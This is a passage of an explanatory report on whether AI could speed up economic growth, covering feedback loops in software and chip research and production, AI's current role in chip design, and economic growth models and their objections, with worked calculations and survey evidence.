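Such profits would shrink as AI work became plentiful. If the price of AI work halved each time the number of chips doubled, total revenue would stay the same, and after a tenfold increase each chip would earn only the $2 it costs. If the price halved with every fourfold increase, the number of chips could grow 100-fold before earnings per chip fell to $2. Cheaper chips would allow further growth, which is one way the loops reinforce each other.

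### Which loops would accelerate

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the returns r for each feedback loop once AI does all the work in it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. When loops operate together, their r values add up, so the total can exceed 1 even if no single loop does.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
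| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4, before a further reduction for physical limits | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from historical data, which suggest an r of about 5 for computing power per dollar. The note assumes that human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces r to 3. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips also allow larger training runs and therefore more capable AI researchers. Finally, it lowers r to about 4, because the easiest improvements will already have been made. Only the starting figure comes from historical data, and the later adjustments change it substantially.

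The argument about production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which puts r at 1, exactly the threshold. If the robots also improve robot technology, r rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could push it back down, although in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages. The 80% therefore depends on improvements in technology outweighing any scarcity.

If the three loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would sustain acceleration would be about 96%, rather than the 90% in the table. The note gives the lower figure because the loops could fail for the same reasons. If extra compute doesn't make AI more capable, both hardware loops are weaker, and if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, all three are weaker.

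These are rough judgements, and the note presents them that way. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. They also don't cover how fast progress would be. Chip production is the loop most likely to sustain acceleration, but it is probably also the slowest to start, because it needs capable robots and new factories.

### From two sectors to the whole economy

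In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive an exact condition for combined feedback loops to produce superexponential growth. The condition is easiest to understand with two research sectors, software and hardware.

Let S be software efficiency (the A of earlier sections) and H the computing power a dollar buys. If spending on chips is constant, AI labour is proportional to S × H. AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research and a share f_H in hardware research, while a fixed number of people do the rest. Doubling AI labour then multiplies software research effort by 2^(f_S), which is 1.41 if AI does half the tasks.

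The parameter β_S is the number of doublings of research effort needed to double software efficiency, so it is the inverse of r. One doubling of AI labour therefore leads eventually to f_S/β_S doublings of software efficiency. By the same reasoning, it leads to f_H/β_H doublings of hardware. Both kinds of progress increase AI labour, and growth accelerates if together they return more than the original doubling:

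f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

For example, suppose that AI does 50% of software research and 12% of hardware research, and that β_S is 1 and β_H is 0.2. The software loop returns 0.5 doublings and the hardware loop 0.6. Either loop would fade by itself, but together they return 1.1, so growth accelerates.

The full model adds the production of goods and services, and research into general technology, which raises productivity across the economy. The condition becomes

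f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f_Y | Share of the tasks in producing goods and services that AI does | varies |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of the tasks in software, hardware and general research that AI does | varies |
| β_S, β_H, β_A | Doublings of research effort needed for one doubling of software efficiency, hardware or general technology | 1, 0.2, 3.1 |
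| α | Share of income that goes to capital, such as buildings and machines | 0.4 |
| 1 − α | Share of income that goes to labour | 0.6 |

The two new terms describe the investment loop. If general technology doubles, output doubles at first. Part of the extra output then pays for more buildings and machines, which raise output again. By the end of this process, output has gone through 1/(1−α) doublings, or about 1.7 when α is 0.4. If a constant share of output is spent on chips, the supply of AI labour grows in the same proportion.

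Automating production works similarly. Doubling AI labour initially produces 0.6 × f_Y doublings of output, because labour earns 60% of income. Investment multiplies this by 1/0.6, giving f_Y doublings. If all production is automated, f_Y is 1, so doubling AI labour produces exactly one doubling of output, as with the robots that build robots. That is enough for exponential growth, and any feedback from research makes growth superexponential.

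With the values in the table, the four terms add up to f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum is 7.54 times that share, so growth accelerates once AI does more than 13% of tasks. The threshold is 17% if AI works only in software and hardware research, and 20% if it works only in hardware research.

These thresholds are low. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's model-development work with only high-level human supervision. If this figure held for all software research and counted as f_S, automating 15% of hardware research would be enough for growth to accelerate, even if nothing else were automated.

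### How much depends on Moore's law

Hardware contributes so much because β_H is very low. The value comes from Moore's law, under which chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. The table shows the thresholds if hardware research has lower returns in the future.

| Doublings of hardware per doubling of research effort (1/β_H) | AI in all four sectors | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
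| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | not even at 100% |
| 0 (chips stop improving) | 39% | not even at 100% | not even at 100% |

One reason to expect lower returns is that computers already help design chips. Chan and colleagues mention this feedback loop, in which better chips power better design tools. The historical estimate attributes all the progress to human researchers, including the part that came from these tools.

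Suppose design tools did a fifth of the research and their computing power doubled 21 times, as chip density did. Total research effort would then have doubled about 7.5 times rather than four times, and 1/β_H would fall from 5 to 2.8. The threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 36%. The figure depends on how much the tools contributed, which is hard to measure, but any contribution raises the threshold.

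Physical limits are another reason, because transistors can't keep shrinking forever. If 1/β_H stayed at its historical value of 5, ten times as much cumulative research would make computing 100,000 times as cheap. But suppose further shrinking could make computing at most 100 times as cheap. At the historical rate of return, research would exhaust this gain once cumulative effort had grown about 2.5-fold. Further progress would then have to come from other changes, such as stacked circuits, better designs or new materials. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, so progress could continue after silicon reaches its limit. But nobody can tell from data on silicon how hard it will be to improve whatever replaces it.

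### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the simulation reached a singularity within six years.

The formula helps explain this result. With the parameter values above, software research contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Full automation of software research puts the economy exactly at the threshold, and the small amount of automation elsewhere pushes it past. Hardware research accounts for three quarters of the excess.

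The result is therefore sensitive to the returns to software research (r), for which earlier estimates range from about 0.4 to 3.6. The other sectors contribute 0.33, so growth accelerates only if software's r is above 0.67. The central estimate for computer chess, 0.83, is above this threshold, but its range extends down to 0.53.

The six-year date is less certain than the prediction that growth will accelerate. The condition includes no delays, so it is the same whether better chips arrive next week or in three years. If each round of hardware improvement takes three years, only two rounds fit into the six years. If hardware can't improve in time, the total falls to 1.08, barely above the threshold, and growth would still accelerate, but much more slowly. The six years also start when software research is fully automated, not today.

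### Bottlenecks and faster automation

The baseline model assumes that plentiful AI labour in some tasks can make up for scarce human labour in others (an elasticity of substitution σ of 1). This assumption is the main reason such low levels of automation have such large effects.

Suppose AI takes over 20% of the tasks in hardware research and does a million times as much of each as people did, while the researchers who used to do those tasks move to the other 80%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, research effort rises about 19-fold. If σ is ½, which means stronger bottlenecks, it rises less than 1.6-fold. In that case, automating a fifth of hardware research is useful but can't sustain an acceleration.

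Davidson, Halperin and colleagues therefore add bottlenecks to the model, and find that the result still holds if automation advances fast enough. As in Tadepalli's model, the tasks AI can't yet do limit research, but that limit rises as AI learns more of them. With σ at ½, the limit quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves.

Growth can keep accelerating only if each halving of people's share of the tasks takes less time than the one before. If the share halves every two years, research effort can grow at most fourfold every two years. This is very fast, but it is exponential, so it can't produce lasting acceleration by itself. The halvings could speed up if better AI automates tasks more quickly, but the last tasks may be the hardest.

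Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, write that rapid automation of both software and hardware research could "in principle" trigger an intelligence explosion. They add that there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

Chip production adds physical bottlenecks. AI can test thousands of circuit designs in simulation, but building a chip factory still requires waiting for concrete to set and for suppliers to build the machines. Robots might eventually do most of the construction work. Until they can, a large AI workforce would produce better designs faster than factories could use them.

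### AI in chip design now

AI is already improving commercial chips. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the components of its AI chips, known as TPUs. AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier generations before laying out new ones. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip has laid out more of the chip with each generation and shortened the design cycle.

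More recent systems also change the circuits themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes how the company used its models to help design Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI. The models redesigned some of the chip's arithmetic circuits. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the total savings as about 13% of the circuit area in the vector units and 10% in the matrix units. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

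These gains are small compared with the hardware trend. Memory accounted for 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026. Even if a 13% saving applied to everything else, the total cost would fall by less than 5%, about two months of progress at the historical rate of 30% a year. To speed up the trend, AI would have to keep finding savings like these.

OpenAI's work with the chip company AMD suggests a larger effect on the speed of design. OpenAI's models improved the power use, performance and area of important parts of AMD's leading AI chip by up to 14%, although engineers had already heavily optimised those parts. OpenAI estimates that this was about a year's worth of design progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture.

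By that estimate, AI made this part of the work at least 2.4 times as fast. But if a full cycle takes three years, one for design and two for building and equipping a factory, making design 2.4 times as fast would shorten the cycle from 36 months to 29. Even instant design would leave the 24 months of factory work.

The Jalapeño chip took nine months to develop, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time. It is unclear how much of this speedup came from AI, since Broadcom, an experienced chip designer, also worked on the project. OpenAI was already using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025 and unveiled the chip in June 2026, so the nine months evidently cover only part of the process.

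AI agents can now complete simple chip designs on their own. In December 2025, the survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* found no case in which agents built on language models had taken an industrial-grade chip to manufacture without human help. Three months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, reported that their agent had turned a 219-word description into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor scored about as well on a standard speed test as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

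That processor was easy to design, partly because the models' training data may have included similar open-source designs. The agent also needed very precise instructions and reasoned poorly about timing. Its successor, described in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), worked for about 80 hours on a harder design, a specialised circuit that compresses the working memory of language models.

Other research offers weaker evidence that agents can design chips autonomously. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested a processor, but a person set the goals, suggested the main design ideas, approved the work and decided when to stop. Deng, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (2026) that it was still unclear whether general-purpose coding agents could reliably take a design from circuit code to a finished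 layout.

All this evidence concerns chip design, and none of it involves robots building factories. It supports a value of f_H above zero, but nobody has measured what share of hardware research AI does. That research also includes developing new materials and manufacturing processes, where each test may require a physical experiment.

The growth of the world's computing power hasn't begun to accelerate either. Additions of AI chips have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023. If sales did accelerate again, that alone wouldn't be evidence of the chip technology loop, because higher spending could also be the cause. A clearer sign would be computing power per dollar growing much faster than its historical 30% a year, and continuing to speed up as AI takes on more of the research.

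## Economic growth when machines can do human work

AI could change how the economy grows even if it never improves itself. Many growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace people in most kinds of work, because labour can then be built up through investment, as machines already can.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek, whose review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, start with the simplest case, in which a machine can do anything a worker can:

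Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. A, which no longer stands for algorithmic efficiency, is the amount each machine produces in a year, and B is the amount each worker produces in a year. If output is measured in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Even if machines substitute perfectly for human workers, explosive growth isn't guaranteed, because growth also depends on how much machines produce relative to their cost. Suppose people invest a share s of output in machines, a share d of the machines wears out each year, and each machine produces A times its own cost a year. In the long run, output then grows at the rate sA − d. If people invest a quarter of output and 10% of machines wear out each year, growth is 2.5% a year when A is 0.5, 15% when A is 1 and 30% when A is 1.6. To reach 30% at these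 rates, each machine has to produce its own cost in about seven and a half months.

Labour's share of output is BL/(AK + BL), which falls towards zero as machines multiply. If A is 1.6 and workers produce everything at first, labour's share falls to 22% after five years and 5.5% after ten. Wages stay the same, because each worker still produces B. By year ten, output is 18 times its starting level, and all the extra income goes to the owners of machines.

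Wages stagnate in this example only because machines are perfect substitutes for workers. In the earlier formula with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2, a 100-fold increase in machines cuts labour's share from 50% to 9% but raises wages 5.5-fold.

If the machines also get better, the growth rate keeps rising. When A starts at 1.6 and improves by 1% a year, output grows by 31% a year at first and by 40% a year after two decades. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

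### A fixed supply of land

Machines also need land and natural resources, which investment can't easily increase. Suppose accumulable inputs earn a share a of income and technology improves at rate g. Capital eventually grows as fast as output, so output growth G equals g + aG, which gives

G = g/(1 − a)

The table shows the result when technology improves by 1% a year.

| Share of accumulable inputs (a) | Long-run growth of output |
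| --- | --- |
| 33% | 1.5% a year |
| 67% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 97% | 33% |

Capital earns about a third of income today. If machines could replace workers, the share of income earned by inputs that can be accumulated would also include what labour now earns, leaving out only the share that goes to natural resources. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share below 5%, so growth would be more than ten times as fast as before. But the result is very sensitive to this share, and growth would be half as fast if it were 10% instead of 5%.

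The formula also gives only the eventual growth rate, which the economy may take a long time to reach. Suppose a is 95%, people invest a quarter of output and 10% of machines wear out each year. If a machine initially produces half its own cost in a year, output grows by only 3.4% a year at first, and growth takes about 63 years to reach 10%. If it initially produces 1.6 times its cost, growth starts near 30% and slowly falls towards 20%. For people alive today, the initial cost of machines relative to their output therefore matters as much as the long-run growth rate.

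All of these figures depend on the assumption that σ between natural resources and other inputs is 1. If σ is lower, resources eventually limit output, and almost all income goes to their owners. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon. Resources' share of income isn't rising noticeably, and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

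### Why automating research alone is less certain

Automating production has a reliable effect on growth because doubling the number of machines can double output, even without new ideas. The effect of automating research is less certain because each discovery can make the next one harder.

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the research but production still needs people. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more machine researchers. With a constant population, this feedback sustains growth only if the returns to research effort (r) are at least 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of only about a third for the economy as a whole. At that value, if the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

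Machine researchers might get better returns than people do. A company could run many copies of its best system, whereas expanding a human research workforce means hiring less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r would be about 0.6 without this decline in ability. Large AI systems might also combine more ideas than a human brain can hold. In addition, r appears to be much higher for chips and software than for the whole economy.

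Other forces could limit the gains. Adding researchers can't speed up experiments that must be done in sequence, or learning that comes only from making and using products. Competition could also weaken the incentive to innovate, because a company earns little from an invention if a rival replaces it almost at once. Trammell and Korinek therefore find outcomes ranging from almost no change to hyperbolic growth. But even a temporary burst of research could matter a great deal if it produced machines that can take over production.

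Aghion and colleagues give a condition for a Type II explosion when machines do only part of the work. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. If σ between tasks is 1, the condition in the notation used here is

r × b/(1 − a) > 1

The table applies it with an r of one third. The shares include work that machines already do.

| Production tasks done by machines | Research tasks done by machines | r × b/(1 − a) |
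| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% (roughly today) | 100% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.7 |

Automating all research falls well short of the threshold if production stays as it is, but automating a fifth of research is enough once machines do 95% of production. The published proof contained an error, but Trammell supplied a correct one.

The condition depends heavily on σ being 1. Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below 1, machines must do every task before growth explodes, so much depends on how far the remaining slow tasks hold back output.

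### Where compute enters

In these models, the price of compute helps determine what a machine worker costs, and the stock of chips limits how many machine workers there can be. Neither determines σ, so neither shows whether machines can replace people.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be. They assume that AI can do all human work, that technology stands still and that labour earns 70% of income. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

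cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that people invest. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hardware and electricity cost about $15,000 per worker at the prices they used. The economy would have to invest at least 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If it takes 10¹⁶ operations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce.

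Cheaper computing can close this gap. In the model, growth becomes about five times as fast when the cost of an AI worker falls tenfold. If price-performance keeps improving by 30% a year, that fall takes about nine years.

The $15,000 figure excludes robot bodies, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest 83% of output. Robots would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them, and office work doesn't need them. The calculation also leaves out wear. If 30% of machines and chips wore out each year, the required investment would double to about 40% of output, even without robots.

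Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That would roughly double the number of researchers in the world but add only about 0.3% to its total workforce. AI could therefore transform research with existing chips, long before there were enough chips to replace most workers.

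Trammell and Korinek's claim that full automation doesn't depend on cheaper machines comes from another of their models, in which a company can buy ordinary equipment or robots that do everything a worker can. As an economy gets richer, equipment per worker and wages both rise, until replacing a worker with a robot is a better investment than buying more equipment. If equipment earns a third of income, this happens when the value of equipment per worker exceeds half the price of a robot.

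Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply that the United States has about $420,000 of capital per worker. By that rule, companies would already buy a robot of this kind for up to about $850,000. If a robot cost $10 million and never got cheaper, and capital per worker grew by 2% a year, companies would start building robots after about 125 years. If the price also fell as fast as the price of computing has, they would start after about nine years.

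The argument assumes that wages keep rising until such a robot is profitable to use. Davidson considers stagnation quite plausible this century if AI doesn't advance enough, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. If growth did stagnate, falling machine prices would matter more, because wages might never rise enough on their own.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

Labour may already have been an accumulable input before industrialisation, when better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested the theory that the result was a larger population that wasn't much richer.

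Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined these ideas in a model that predicts hyperbolic population growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. The growth rates in the table come from the population figures that DeLong's *Estimating world GDP* (1998) took from Kremer.

| Period | World population at the start | Average annual growth |
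| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |

Growth clearly sped up over the whole period, but not steadily. It was slower in the first millennium AD than in the thousand years before.

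Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in size, climate, crops and animals, so the match doesn't prove that population caused the differences in technology.

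Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of world output over the same twelve thousand years to fit a model that includes random shocks. If the pattern continues, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and Roodman (2026) gets the same date. Roodman considers infinite output implausible, and notes that if natural resources can run down, an explosion can turn into a collapse.

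The early data are weak. The estimates of income per person that DeLong used begin only in 1820. One of his methods for earlier centuries assumes a constant relationship between income and population growth, so the resulting output figures largely repeat the population figures. Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BC and 1500. Many economic historians see a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution instead of a long acceleration, and growth then was faster than Roodman's model predicts. If they are right, that one jump gives little basis for predicting when another would happen.

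Recent growth doesn't fit the model either. Davidson notes that long-run models of this kind imply world output should already be growing by about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. When he adjusted for this, the predicted explosion came about 40 years later.

Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because, from about 1880, people in industrialising countries had fewer children as they got richer, so higher output no longer produced more people and more ideas. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since then. Another possibility is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson replies that in several growth models, output would have kept accelerating despite this if population had kept growing with output. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the same family of models that the history is supposed to support.

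If the demographic explanation is right, the process that produced the old trend has stopped, so Roodman's date isn't a forecast. Machines that replace workers could restart that process, because higher output would again lead to more labour. The historical record is then evidence about how such machines would affect growth, but not about when they will arrive.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu judge whether each of nine objections would prevent explosive growth if AI could do most human work.

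| Objection | Their main reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains are so large that a lasting worldwide restriction is hard to maintain | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Land and energy leave room for roughly 100-fold growth | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | The last tasks that machines take over raise output most, so growth is fastest at the end | Unlikely |
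| Unreliable AI will need human supervision | A large share of tasks would have to need it | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Past errors in output statistics have been small | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human work | Output could still rise about eightfold if this covered a quarter of tasks | Very unlikely |
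| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits will stop growth | They are still very far away | Very unlikely |

Some of these replies support only a short burst of growth. At 30% a year, a 100-fold increase takes less than 18 years. An eightfold increase counts as explosive only if it happens within eight years, and the economy might then slow again.

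The reply on regulation draws on Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the country banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad. This suggests that one country can't easily stop a useful technology from spreading. It is weaker evidence about a restriction that all the leading countries want.

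Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed, there can still be a substantial chance that at least one does. If the five in the "unlikely" group each had an independent 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one would prevent it would be 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent because, for example, an AI that is very good at solving problems would find ways around several bottlenecks at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most human work, and consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

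Davidson's 2021 report is more cautious. It gives sufficiently advanced AI a more than 30% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, explosive growth a more than one-in-three chance, for a combined probability of more than 10%. Davidson's own best guess for the combined probability was about 30%. After five years of rapid progress, the probability for AI's arrival now looks low, but that progress is much weaker evidence about how the economy would respond.

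In a survey of economists that Davidson cites, every respondent was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey didn't mention advanced AI, so the answers don't show how much growth these economists would expect if machines could do most work.

Several of the objections depend on how well plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output, which would delay the large gains.

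## Weak links and the record of cheap computing

Jones bases this argument partly on what happened as computing became much cheaper. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, or almost 27 doublings. Over the same period, US income per person less than tripled, growing by about 2% a year as it had since the 1870s. Someone in 1970 who predicted explosive growth from the hardware trend would have been wrong for half a century.

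Computers may still have mattered a great deal. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If growth would have been 1.5% a year without cheap computing, computers made Americans about 28% richer over 50 years, even though growth didn't visibly accelerate.

Computing remains a small part of the economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen even faster than their use has grown.

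Jones attributes this pattern to weak links. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones had already used the idea in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010) to help explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. For example, a factory with excellent machines produces little if its electricity keeps failing.

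### What a free task is worth

A short calculation shows how little one very cheap input can add. Suppose a task such as writing software earns a share s of all income. Let X be the amount of software and Z the amount of everything else, both starting at 1. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, then

output = 1/(s/X + (1 − s)/Z)

If software becomes free and unlimited, s/X falls to zero and output rises from 1 to 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so output rises by about 2%, to 1/0.98. In the same way, if one stage of a journey takes 2% of the time, making it instantaneous raises the average speed by about 2%.

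For any σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives this factor for several shares and values of σ.

| σ | 2% of the economy becomes free | One third | Half | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

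Free software adds little in every row except the last. But for larger parts of the economy, the gain depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example from Jones's essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. That matches a σ of 0.2, whereas with a σ of 0.75 output would rise eightfold.

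The formula also treats everyone who used to do the free tasks as idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would get twice as much labour in Jones's example, and output would rise by 138% instead of 19%. Many people couldn't switch so easily, but 19% is still closer to a lower limit than to a best guess.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers, mostly from 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that σ should be no higher. They also cite computing's falling share of income, because an input that gets cheaper loses income share when σ is below 1.

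That share has fallen much less than a low σ alone would predict. If computing power per dollar improved by 30% a year, a dollar bought about 700 times as much of it after 25 years. With a σ of 0.5 and computers doing the same tasks throughout, their share would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.2%, but it dropped only to 3.0%. To match the actual fall without any new tasks, σ would have to be about 0.94. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because computers also gain income when they take over more tasks. But then the share depends on both σ and the number of tasks computers do, so it can't be used alone to estimate σ.

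### When a steady hardware trend is enough

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked under what conditions steady progress in computing would make the whole economy accelerate. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers and software). Information capital becomes more productive at a constant rate, and people invest a fixed share of output in making more of it. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

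| σ | Information capital's share of income | Growth of output per worker in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | falls to zero | falls to zero |
| Exactly 1 | stays constant | stays constant |
| Above 1 | rises towards 100% | rises without limit |

In the middle case, if information capital earns a third of income and improves by 10% a year, output per worker eventually grows by 5% a year.

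When σ is above 1, growth accelerates because output responds more strongly to information capital as its share rises, and because higher output funds more investment in it. Eventually output becomes almost proportional to information capital. At that point, if the capital's productivity improves by 10% a year, the part of growth that comes from investment doubles about every seven years.

This is an exception to the rule that exponential growth in an input produces only exponential growth in output. The economy accelerates even though chips improve at a constant rate and AI never improves itself. A continuing hardware trend would therefore support explosive growth if σ were above 1, but we can't determine σ from the trend.

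Even in this favourable case, acceleration takes a long time. Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year. Growth took about 70 years to go "off the charts". By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus also considered consumer spending. If people spent a rising share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest, the economy's growth would approach the growth rate of those industries but couldn't exceed it. In US data on 89 kinds of consumption from 1929 to 2012, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending. This lowered growth by about 0.1% a year.

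### Six tests

Nordhaus then applied six tests to the US economy, counting growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital earns about 80% of income. The table pairs his results with newer evidence.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is σ between capital and labour above 1? | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 |
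| Is productivity growth rising? | No | 2.3% a year since late 2019, against 2.2% since 1947 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but it wouldn't reach 80% until about 2100 | Labour's share is at a record low of 52.7% |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No | Spending on data centres pushes the ratio up |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but it would take over a century to dominate | Big cloud companies' investment has grown about 70% a year |
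| Is hidden progress in computing speeding up other industries? | No | Manufacturing output per hour has grown 0.3% a year since late 2019 |

He concluded that the singularity "is not near". Four of his results were negative or ambiguous, and the two positive ones suggested it was about a century away. On the first test, he found some evidence that σ between information capital and other inputs was above 1, the condition for acceleration, although σ for equipment may have been lower since 2000.

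The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newer figures, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), show that output per hour at US businesses outside farming has grown faster since late 2019 than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. Part of the improvement came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. The first estimate, in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), was 0.3 percentage points lower, so the revision was larger than the difference from the long-run average.

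Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed. In March, Imas (2026) saw signs of AI gains in revised data (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). In August, Syverson (2026) wrote that the economy-wide data couldn't yet show whether AI was having an effect, or how large it was.

A lasting rise in productivity growth would be evidence that the economy has left its old path, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Output per hour also rises when companies give workers more equipment, which is why Nordhaus tested total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital don't explain. A rise could also be temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Slow growth today isn't strong evidence against a later acceleration, since growth in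 Nordhaus's simulation takes off only after decades.

Capital's share of income, counted as everything that doesn't go to labour, was 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% in about 2096. His original projection had almost the same date, so the share has kept rising without obviously accelerating. At one percentage point a year, it would reach 80% in about 2059.

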